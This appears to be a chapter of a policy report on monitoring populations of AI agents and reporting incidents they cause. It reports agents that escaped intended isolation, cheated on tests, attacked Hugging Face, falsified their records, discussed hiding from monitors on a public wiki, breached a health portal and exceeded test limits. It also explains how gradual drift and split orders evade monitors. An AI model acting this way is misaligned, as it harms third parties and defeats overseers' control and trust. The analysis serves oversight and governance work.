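Population-level monitoring means measuring the joint behaviour of many agents while they run, rather than checking each agent's record. In the irrigation case, a court could consider the matter only after the barn had flooded. Someone who had added up the three agents' margins during the job would have foreseen the excess and could have stopped the pumps.

Monitoring uses logs of single agents, but the three companies could keep perfect logs and still learn nothing if nobody combined them. It covers whichever agents actually meet, while testing before release uses agents the tester chose. Monitoring should also detect trouble sooner than counting incidents, which begins only after somebody has noticed harm, but it would also flag many changes that turn out to be harmless.

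### What a monitor needs

To detect the run early, the wholesalers whose medicine ran out overnight would first have had to decide which buyers to count as part of the population. It should include the 500 purchasing agents, because each reacts to the stock that the others leave, but not the hospitals that order by phone, although the shortage harms them. Agents that buy from different wholesalers affect one another, so the wholesalers would have had to pool their figures.

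They would then need a complete or sampled record of orders and a measure to track in it, such as the number of bulk orders since midnight. If each agent places a bulk order on one day in 50, the baseline is 10 a day with a standard deviation of about 3. An alarm set at 20, roughly three standard deviations above the baseline, would go off by chance about once a year. On the night of the run, it would have gone off when bulk orders had taken 1,600 of the 40,000 packs.

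A sample of one agent in ten would have been much less useful. It would contain one bulk order on an average day and about two at the time of the alarm, but it would also contain two or more on one ordinary day in four. Sampling single messages is even worse for studying interaction, because a random 1% of messages includes both a question and its reply in only one exchange in 10,000.

Finally, someone with the authority to ration the remaining stock has to be on duty. Otherwise the wholesalers could record the shortage but not prevent it.

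Setting the baseline is the hardest part, because agents change for good reasons as well as bad ones. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) adapted the control chart, which factories use to detect when a process drifts. They ask every agent the same questions at regular intervals, convert the answers into numbers, and calculate how far the group as a whole has moved. The chart raises an alarm when the result is too many standard deviations from the average of an earlier period.

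In the main simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o mini learned the answers to 50 questions from one another, and the correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time. With a baseline fixed on rounds 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly raised alarms even though the agents were only learning the new correct answers. A moving baseline taken from the latest 200 rounds avoided most of these alarms.

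Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a planted phrase in place of real answers, in up to 75% of its replies. The chart detected this change when it was phased in over 10 rounds. When it was phased in over 800 rounds, the moving baseline adjusted to it and the chart mostly raised no alarm, while the other agents became less accurate and did not recover. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor must use either a fixed baseline, which flags honest learning, or a moving one, which misses sabotage that is gradual enough.

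### Four measures and what each would catch

The simplest measure is how similar agents' decisions are. A monitor can count how many agents make the same choice within an hour and compare that with the count for an ordinary hour. This would catch herding and correlated failure. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for synchronised price moves in marketplaces, and for bids that reinforce one another. Timing helps to identify the cause, since agents that act at once are probably reacting to the same signal, while agents that act one after another may be reacting to each other. A monitor that tracks only purchases still could not distinguish a panic from a sensible response to an outbreak.

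Density measures how many of the possible links between agents are in use. Among 500 agents there are 124,750 pairs, so if 1,000 pairs exchange messages in a day, the density is 0.8%. More links give an error more ways to spread. In the earlier cascade example, one extra onward link per agent let a fault spread through the whole population. A monitor could report such an increase before any agent had failed. But density counts only the links that somebody has thought to include. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied exchanged no messages, so a density based on messages would have been zero.

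A monitor can measure how fast an error or a convention spreads by counting the agents that newly adopt it in each period. If 4 agents repeat a false claim in the first hour, 6 more in the second and 9 more in the third, each hour's count is 1.5 times the last. At that rate the claim would reach its 500th agent in the eleventh hour, so a daily report could come too late. The method works well for a known error, such as a wrong dosage, but is much harder to apply to a convention that nobody expects, because counting requires knowing what to look for.

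The concentration of traffic among models shows how many agents would fail together if one model failed. A common index adds up the squares of the models' shares of traffic, which gives the chance that two requests picked at random run on the same model. Two models with half the traffic each score 0.5. Four models score 0.52 if one has 70% of the traffic and the others have 10% each, so the two extra models offer no protection by this measure. The index treats different models as independent, but research on how similar their answers are gives reason to doubt this.

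The size of the population may matter too. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents become more capable by collaborating, and a population above a certain size starts to grow unchecked. A test with only a few agents would not reveal this danger. The paper presents the result as a demonstration from a few assumptions, and nobody has shown that real agents have such a threshold. The possibility is still a reason to count agents, although counting them is difficult.

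### What existing studies have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied agents through the tools that developers publish for them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP servers are small programs that each offer one or more tools, for example to read a calendar or send a payment. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help filter out documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

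The model also sorted the tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. Fourteen people with postgraduate training in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of servers that could carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a trend Stein examined in a collaboration with the Bank of England. Public tools can give early warning of such trends. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar was on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

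The study also shows that agents' dependence on tools is concentrated in a few servers. On npm, one of the two package registries that supplied the download figures, the top 13 servers (1%) had 79% of downloads. A fault in one of them could reach many agents on the same day.

However, downloads are only weak evidence of use. A downloaded tool may be used thousands of times or never, and the figures leave out private and cached copies. Half of the downloads in the latest period were of general-purpose tools, and downloads of a tool that controls a web browser don't show what the agent does there. Stein adds that the method will stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as needed.

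Model providers can directly observe how their models are used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's API. Nearly half concerned software engineering. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

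Anthropic had to analyse each call separately because it cannot reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same agent session. It also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were real or simulated. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding product. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 of these sessions from about 235,000 people, but they all came from one product that is used mostly for programming.

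*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its agent Codex, found that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In a commentary of the same title, Vaughan (2026) describes the data as samples of 0.1% to 4% of active users. Vaughan reports that in one week in June, about 64% of individual users never ran more than one agent at a time, while 29% of OpenAI's own staff ran five or more at once. The busiest 1% of staff each accumulated at least 71 hours of agent running time a day, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop. Counting accounts would therefore badly undercount agents. The Next Web points out that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product.

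These studies describe how people use agents. None measured whether one agent's behaviour changed another's, so they supply only parts of a monitor (a record, some categories, and a baseline for ordinary use).

### Who can see what

The table shows what each party could observe under the three tiers of governance. It assumes that each party is monitoring the agents, though many are not.

| Party | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
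|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models, often without knowing which belong to one agent | The same, from several firms | The same, but nothing from models that people run on their own computers |
| Deployer | Full records of every agent it knows about | Its own agents, and what other firms' agents send them | Its own agents, and what strangers' agents send them |
| Platform | Usually the deployer itself | Every bid, price and message on the platform, but not the agents' instructions | Only its own corner of the environment |
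| Payment firm | Purchases from outside suppliers | Payments through its own network | Payments through its own network, with an agent visible only if it is declared |
| Network firm | Very little, since most traffic stays inside | Timing and volume of traffic, but seldom its encrypted content | The same, plus the identity of agents that announce themselves |
| State | What it can legally demand from the deployer | What it can demand from the platform and participants | Public tools, surveys, and data from firms within its reach |

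A single organisation has the best view, provided it knows which agents it has. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for agents that staff have installed without permission. It searches employees' computers for traces such as the configuration files that list an agent's tools, which remain even when the agent is not running. The version its developers evaluated reads only the files in a user's profile, so it misses tool connections that a programmer declared inside a project.

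Under federated governance, the platform is the natural monitor because it sees all the sellers' prices at once. Reid and colleagues propose that its terms also require participants to share their own monitoring data. A platform can act on what it finds without identifying a culprit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market whose agents herd towards early bets and suppress minority views. The operator could delay publishing the overall positions, then measure whether the herding stops. But a platform that earns a commission on each sale may profit from high prices, so a regulator would need some access of its own.

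Reid and colleagues conclude that an open environment has, by default, no point from which to observe the population of agents and no one to maintain the monitoring. Payment firms come closest to having such a view of purchases. For example, a bank could use Mastercard's Agent Pay to notice 10,000 agents buying the same product in a minute, but it would not see agents exchanging false information without making a payment.

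No one can see the combined traffic of all the model providers, or routinely follow a chain of actions from one company's agent through a second company's to a third. In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that no framework required or even enabled AI laboratories to evaluate problems between their respective agents. Agents that run on downloadable models are largely out of sight because, as Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, such models make it harder for developers to observe incidents.

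Nobody has a reliable count of AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. Some registrations may have been active agents and others duplicates, and agent IDs would help tell them apart only if most agents carried one. Without a count, a regulator who learns of 50 harmful episodes cannot tell whether they are a large or tiny share of the total.

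Only the state could combine several of these views, since it can compel firms to hand over data. Stein compares the sources the state could use. Public tools give the earliest signs but reveal little about who uses them, while interviews with regulated companies give precise information, but months or years late. Usage data from providers is both broad and detailed, if the state can get it. Stein suggests that financial authorities could start by tracking what share of all transactions agents make, and whether agents' transactions cluster in certain markets or at certain times.

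### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose agents cause harm in 1 episode in 10,000, where an episode is one hour of activity in one marketplace. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million episodes.

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
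| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1 in 106, are correct. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take more than 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

At these proportions, a system that acts on every alarm interferes with about 105 harmless episodes for each harmful one it catches. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than 105 times as much harm after a true alarm as it causes after a false one. Holding a pharmacy's bulk order for ten minutes might meet that standard, because the delay does almost no harm and a run on medicine can kill people. Suspending the pharmacy's agent for a day almost certainly would not. An automatic system could safely save extra records or ask a buyer to confirm an order, but halts and limits that affect whole populations would require stronger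 evidence.

A second check helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Another detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the 10,094 alarms, would keep about 90 of the 95 true ones and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. Two detectors built on the same language model would probably share many mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms. A second check based on a different kind of evidence would be better, such as checking whether a public health warning explains a surge in orders.

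The detector's accuracy is uncertain because confirmed cases of harm between agents are scarce. A developer who has 20 known cases and catches 19 of them can report a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to almost 100%. Checking alarms against independent records, as Akkil and colleagues did in Emergence World, corrects false alarms but does not reveal cases the detector missed.

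Drug regulators have long worked with signals this weak. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of containing no case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep watching after they approve a drug. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions, and statisticians look for drugs whose reports mention a particular reaction unusually often. An excess normally leads to further study before anyone considers withdrawing the drug. The US regulator's Sentinel system also sends questions to insurers and health systems, which search their own records and return mainly totals. Regulators of agents could copy both practices, but they would lack a good estimate of how many agents are in use, whereas drug regulators know roughly how many people take a medicine. Most side effects also affect only the patient taking the drug. Antibiotic resistance is a closer parallel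 because resistant bacteria may spread even if every patient recovers, so health agencies track it across whole populations.

### Privacy, secrets and evasion

An agent's records can reveal its user's health, finances and movements, so a monitor that reads everything would be a serious intrusion. Many useful measures need far less data. The wholesalers' alarm uses only the time and size of each order. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, which Reid and colleagues cite, 13 banks jointly improved their detection of fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Protecting privacy still makes monitoring less complete. Anthropic excludes groups of actions that too few customers perform, which protects those customers but hides rare uses, and some of the most dangerous uses may be rare.

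Companies will also object to revealing their prices and suppliers before competitors can see them in the market. This objection isn't only self-interested, because pooling current sales data could make it easier for the companies, or their agents, to collude. A neutral body could receive the data and send back only alarms. It should be careful about publishing even those during an episode, because some agents will buy more if they read that medicine stocks are falling unusually fast.

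The cost of monitoring depends on the measure. Comparing every pair among 100,000 agents takes about five billion comparisons, while counting how many agents made each choice takes one pass through the data. Helm and colleagues simulated their chart with up to 100,000 agents, using a simple formula in place of the language model to keep costs down. Staff time for checking alarms will probably cost more than computing, because so many alarms are false. This favours starting in areas where a failure would be serious and records already exist, such as payments or medicine supply.

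A body that could watch all agents would hold enormous power, since it could follow people's private lives and competing businesses. Pooling only totals reduces the danger, but tracing an error from one agent to the next requires records that identify the agents. This objection is very strong against a single monitor for the whole economy, but weak against wholesalers counting orders they receive anyway. Separate monitors for separate markets would miss some harm that crosses between them, but that seems acceptable until somebody shows that such harm is common.

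A final difficulty is that agents and firms adapt to monitoring. Kolt relates Goodhart's law to AI: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A pharmacy that knows about the alarm for bulk orders can place four orders of 20 packs instead of one of 80. Agents may also adapt without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to avoid setting off a monitor of their messages may push them towards collusion that the monitor cannot detect. They recommend keeping the exact conditions for an intervention hidden, although firms could fairly complain about being penalised under a rule they cannot read.

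A measure of the outcome itself is harder to evade. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to send messages, so there were no communications to monitor. An outcome measure can also avoid part of the problem with baselines that Helm and colleagues identified. The wholesalers could calculate how many packs the hospitals need for a week and raise an alarm whenever stock approaches that number. The limit would stay the same even if the agents' behaviour changed slowly, and splitting an order into four would not affect it.

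## Reporting incidents that many agents cause together

Unlike monitoring, incident reporting starts only when somebody notices an event and tells an authority. Most reporting rules rely on a provider to notice that its own system has failed. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents worked together in a way nobody had planned, and about 700 of them attacked another company. This is the best-documented incident of its kind, yet lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it to anyone.

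### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. Some of these agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message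 board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The table lists the main events. The two disclosure dates come from Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents have joined and sent over 1,000 messages |
| 9 July | Another agent with the same task joins and starts assigning work |
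| 10 July | An agent posts working login details for Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents turn to the attack, and by the afternoon they can run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end, including those of all the main coordinators, and the attack subsides |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents were responsible |

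The agent that joined on 9 July became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents recruited those with little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the board useful information. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting shared tools, though they still sometimes came into conflict.

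Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. Without the message board, an agent with the same false belief would mostly have wasted its own time.

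Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they described it as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the board's research to be useful and partly because they tended to help other agents.

### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, after OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Some of the agents they were investigating ran on the same model. An AI-assisted essay in the newsletter Contraptions highlights their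 warning that the model would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This may have made the agents look more impressive or better organised than they were.

The number of messages and the order of events are fairly certain because the board records them, but the agents' motives are less certain. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents had also falsified part of the record of what they did. The investigators found only small, test falsifications but could not rule out more skillful ones that they had missed.

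OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover and excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

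Critics thought these terms too restrictive. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who said that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

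### A new collective behaviour or a security failure

Some commentators regard the attack as a new kind of collective behaviour. The agents divided the work and left records that outlasted individual runs. Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results.

Others see an ordinary security failure. Contraptions summarises security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's argument that OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards in poorly isolated systems and did not monitor them adequately. The agents exploited familiar kinds of weaknesses. In Khlaaf's view, words such as "rogue" can hide the fact that people gave these agents poorly specified goals and a poorly secured environment.

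Both descriptions can be true. Poor security let the agents reach each other and the internet, and better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But poor security does not explain why hundreds of agents dropped other projects to take part. According to Contraptions, OpenAI describes one agent that had recognised the attack as unauthorised harm, but treated another agent's "GO" message, which came with a deadline, as permission and went ahead.

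Testing one agent could have revealed the tendency to cheat, and METR had reported months earlier that models often tried to cheat on its hardest tests. But such a test would not have shown how a "GO" from one agent would affect the others, so the incident is partly emergent. Measuring how much the agents' interaction contributed would require running the same agents in equally weak isolation but without a message board, and nobody has published such a comparison.

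### What OpenAI had to report

The table compares the reporting duties. Frontier developers are companies that train models above the computing threshold set by American state laws. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Not covered |
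| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Probably covered, as a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
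| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | 72 hours | Not yet in force, with essentially the same threshold as SB 53 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and the list of those systems does not include agents in a hacking test. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, so hardly any provider can be required to report yet. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected final guidance on Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's page on the guidance has only the 2025 draft.

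Article 55 is the EU duty that matters for OpenAI. Its text sets no number of days. Nolan gives limits of 15 and 2 days, which come from the Code of Practice that OpenAI has signed. Under the Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident or malfunction is serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
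- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

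The uncertainty has already affected what companies report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on a later security incident, RubyGems, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI.

Whether the Act covers incidents during testing is also disputed. The Act exempts research, and both OpenAI's attack and a similar case at Anthropic happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover them for this reason. The AI Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient, and in October it sent formal requests for information. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU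 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk, in which case regulators would not have to treat the test itself as a use of the model on the market.

The American laws define incidents more narrowly. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all require reports of "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

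When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The transcripts later showed that they had, but mostly to fool the automated scorer, which is not clearly one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The second condition is easier to meet, because the ExploitGym test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. Catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, records that Californian officials said the attack did not meet their threshold.

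California would learn little even from a reportable incident, because the law requires hardly more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also criticise the fourth category because a company must report an incident only once it knows that the incident involved deception and greater risk, although finding this out is a large part of the reason for reporting.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

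DseWiki is a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. From May 2026, AI agents used it as a message board to share test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that two outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, though one agent could have used several names. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backup pages.

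Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI confirmed it only after the story appeared, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The European Commission then said that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI had declined to tell two members of the US Congress whether there were other cases like the Hugging Face one.

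Agents filled a quiet wiki with unwanted pages, and the harm was far below any of the thresholds. Under SB 53's deception category, the wiki incident may be a stronger case than the Hugging Face one, because the agents discussed hiding from human monitors as well as cheating on tests. But a developer could still deny that the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover these events.

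The wiki case also suggests that such behaviour doesn't arise only in tests of hacking. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the agents' task as web research, for which they had some legitimate access to the internet.

The breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, involved only one agent as far as anyone has reported, so it is more useful as an example of slow reporting than of joint causes. The agent gained access in June 2026, and the government learned of it in September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

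If OpenAI waited one month to report the breach after noticing it, it had probably taken about two months to notice. A 72-hour reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have removed most of the one-month wait, but it would not have shortened the two months before discovery. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller case with the same pattern. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

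Even if OpenAI had met every deadline, the laws in the table would have done little for Australia, because they require a developer to notify a European or American authority but not the victim. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission would be simple to state and would not depend on how much harm followed.

### When no provider caused the harm

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so one company had the records and could explain what had happened. Harm that agents with different owners cause together is harder to report. In the earlier medicine example, 500 purchasing agents from several vendors emptied the wholesalers' warehouses overnight. Those agents were not high-risk, but suppose they had been, and patients had died because hospitals ran out of the medicine. A vendor with 100 customers would find that its agents had ordered as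 designed and taken a fifth of the stock. Since the other four fifths would have been plenty for the hospitals, that vendor could reasonably conclude that its system had not led to the deaths, and so could every other vendor.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by one system. It argues that the guidance should recognise interaction between systems as a cause and include harm that builds up over many events. For example, when pricing algorithms pushed up German petrol prices, no single price change looked like an incident.

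The Act covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and indirect causes as well as direct ones, so the Commission could advise every provider whose system contributed substantially to a harm to report it, even if the system worked properly. But guidance cannot add to the four harms listed in the Act. Higher fuel prices do not injure anyone or damage property, so they would probably remain outside the definition however the Commission described their cause.

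A provider may also be unable to tell whether an incident has passed a threshold. Suppose agents from ten developers together cause $2 billion in damage, and each developer can trace $200 million of it to its own agents. SB 53 covers a model that materially contributes to more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so all ten might owe a report if the other conditions were met, but none of them would know this from its own records.

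Matias and Zhang describe another group of incidents that developers cannot report. They cite University of Toronto research showing that freely available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the firms that build and use agents. They would base the duty to report on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because the amount of computing that went into its model is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

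### Seven proposals from GovAI

GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- require more reliable attribution of agents
- specify which data developers must keep
- test safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly
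- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would have made the most difference in 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents because they could have caused harm, even though they did not. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A report then would have given regulators and other companies several weeks before the July test to ask how well the agents were isolated. However, OpenAI could have reported only what it had noticed, and according to Seetharaman and Satter, the Hugging Face attack went undetected for more than a week.

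An independent investigation would address the complaints about METR's access. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate the next crash. An AI investigator with similar powers could have looked at the training incidents and the later compromise, which OpenAI had excluded. It would still have needed AI to read the transcripts, but it could at least have used another company's model so that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't judging its own copies.

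The wiki shows the value of attribution. The moderator who was deleting pages in June had nobody to contact. The researchers later linked the agents to OpenAI through their names, server logs that pointed to a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses, and visits to the site from OpenAI staff. An agent ID would have been quicker, but agents that were evading restrictions could have left it out. The company's network would have to attach the ID, so that no agent could send a message without it.

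For incidents involving several companies, data retention rules may matter more than GovAI's short recommendation suggests. If one company deletes its logs after 30 days and another after 90, an investigator who starts on day 60 will find only the second company's logs. A common minimum retention period would help, as would a power to order every company involved to keep its records as soon as anyone reports an incident.

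Events after July lend the last proposal some support. Matias and Zhang note that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. News of one failure evidently prompted others to search their own logs. They learned of that failure because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish, though the law did not require either company to share what it had learned with competitors.

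GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers, though. They would do little about the medicine shortage, because no developer lost control of a model and each vendor's agents did what its customers wanted.

### Reports from people outside the company

People who are affected by an incident, or who notice it, can report it without knowing which agent was responsible. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft EU guidance gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to do so. Events in 2026 support their objection. Outside researchers found the wiki, and volunteers then kept finding more sites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. Fortune (2026) reported several other websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without permission.

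For joint incidents, the design of the report form matters as much as the right to submit it. On most forms, the reporter must first identify the system that failed. On a better form, the reporter would enter when the event happened, what it affected and which agents were present, and could give the cause as "unknown". Someone also has to compare the reports. Suppose each of the 500 pharmacies and clinics reports an odd bulk order by its agent about once a year. The authority would receive one or two such reports on an average day, each trivial on its own. If it received 40 after a single night, it would know that the agents had reacted to something together, even if no pharmacy had noticed more than its own order.

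Such reports would probably arrive too late to stop a shortage that develops overnight. They could still prevent the next one, and they would supply some of the confirmed cases that developers of monitoring systems lack. They would also contain many errors. A person who sees strange edits on a website cannot easily distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program, and a competitor might file false reports. An authority should therefore treat an outside report as a reason to request records, not as proof that a company did something wrong.

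### The US federal process

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report these incidents. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the Trump White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way to disclose them. The next day, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

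These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. The practices define near misses separately and provide channels for reporting both to the agencies. They also call for companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot tamper with, and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

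This definition fits the recent cases far better than SB 53's does. The Hugging Face attack plainly qualifies. The wiki probably does too, if OpenAI had told its agents to read the web without posting to it. Hoefer gives another example, in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice version of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. This harmed nobody, but Anthropic reported it to the government.

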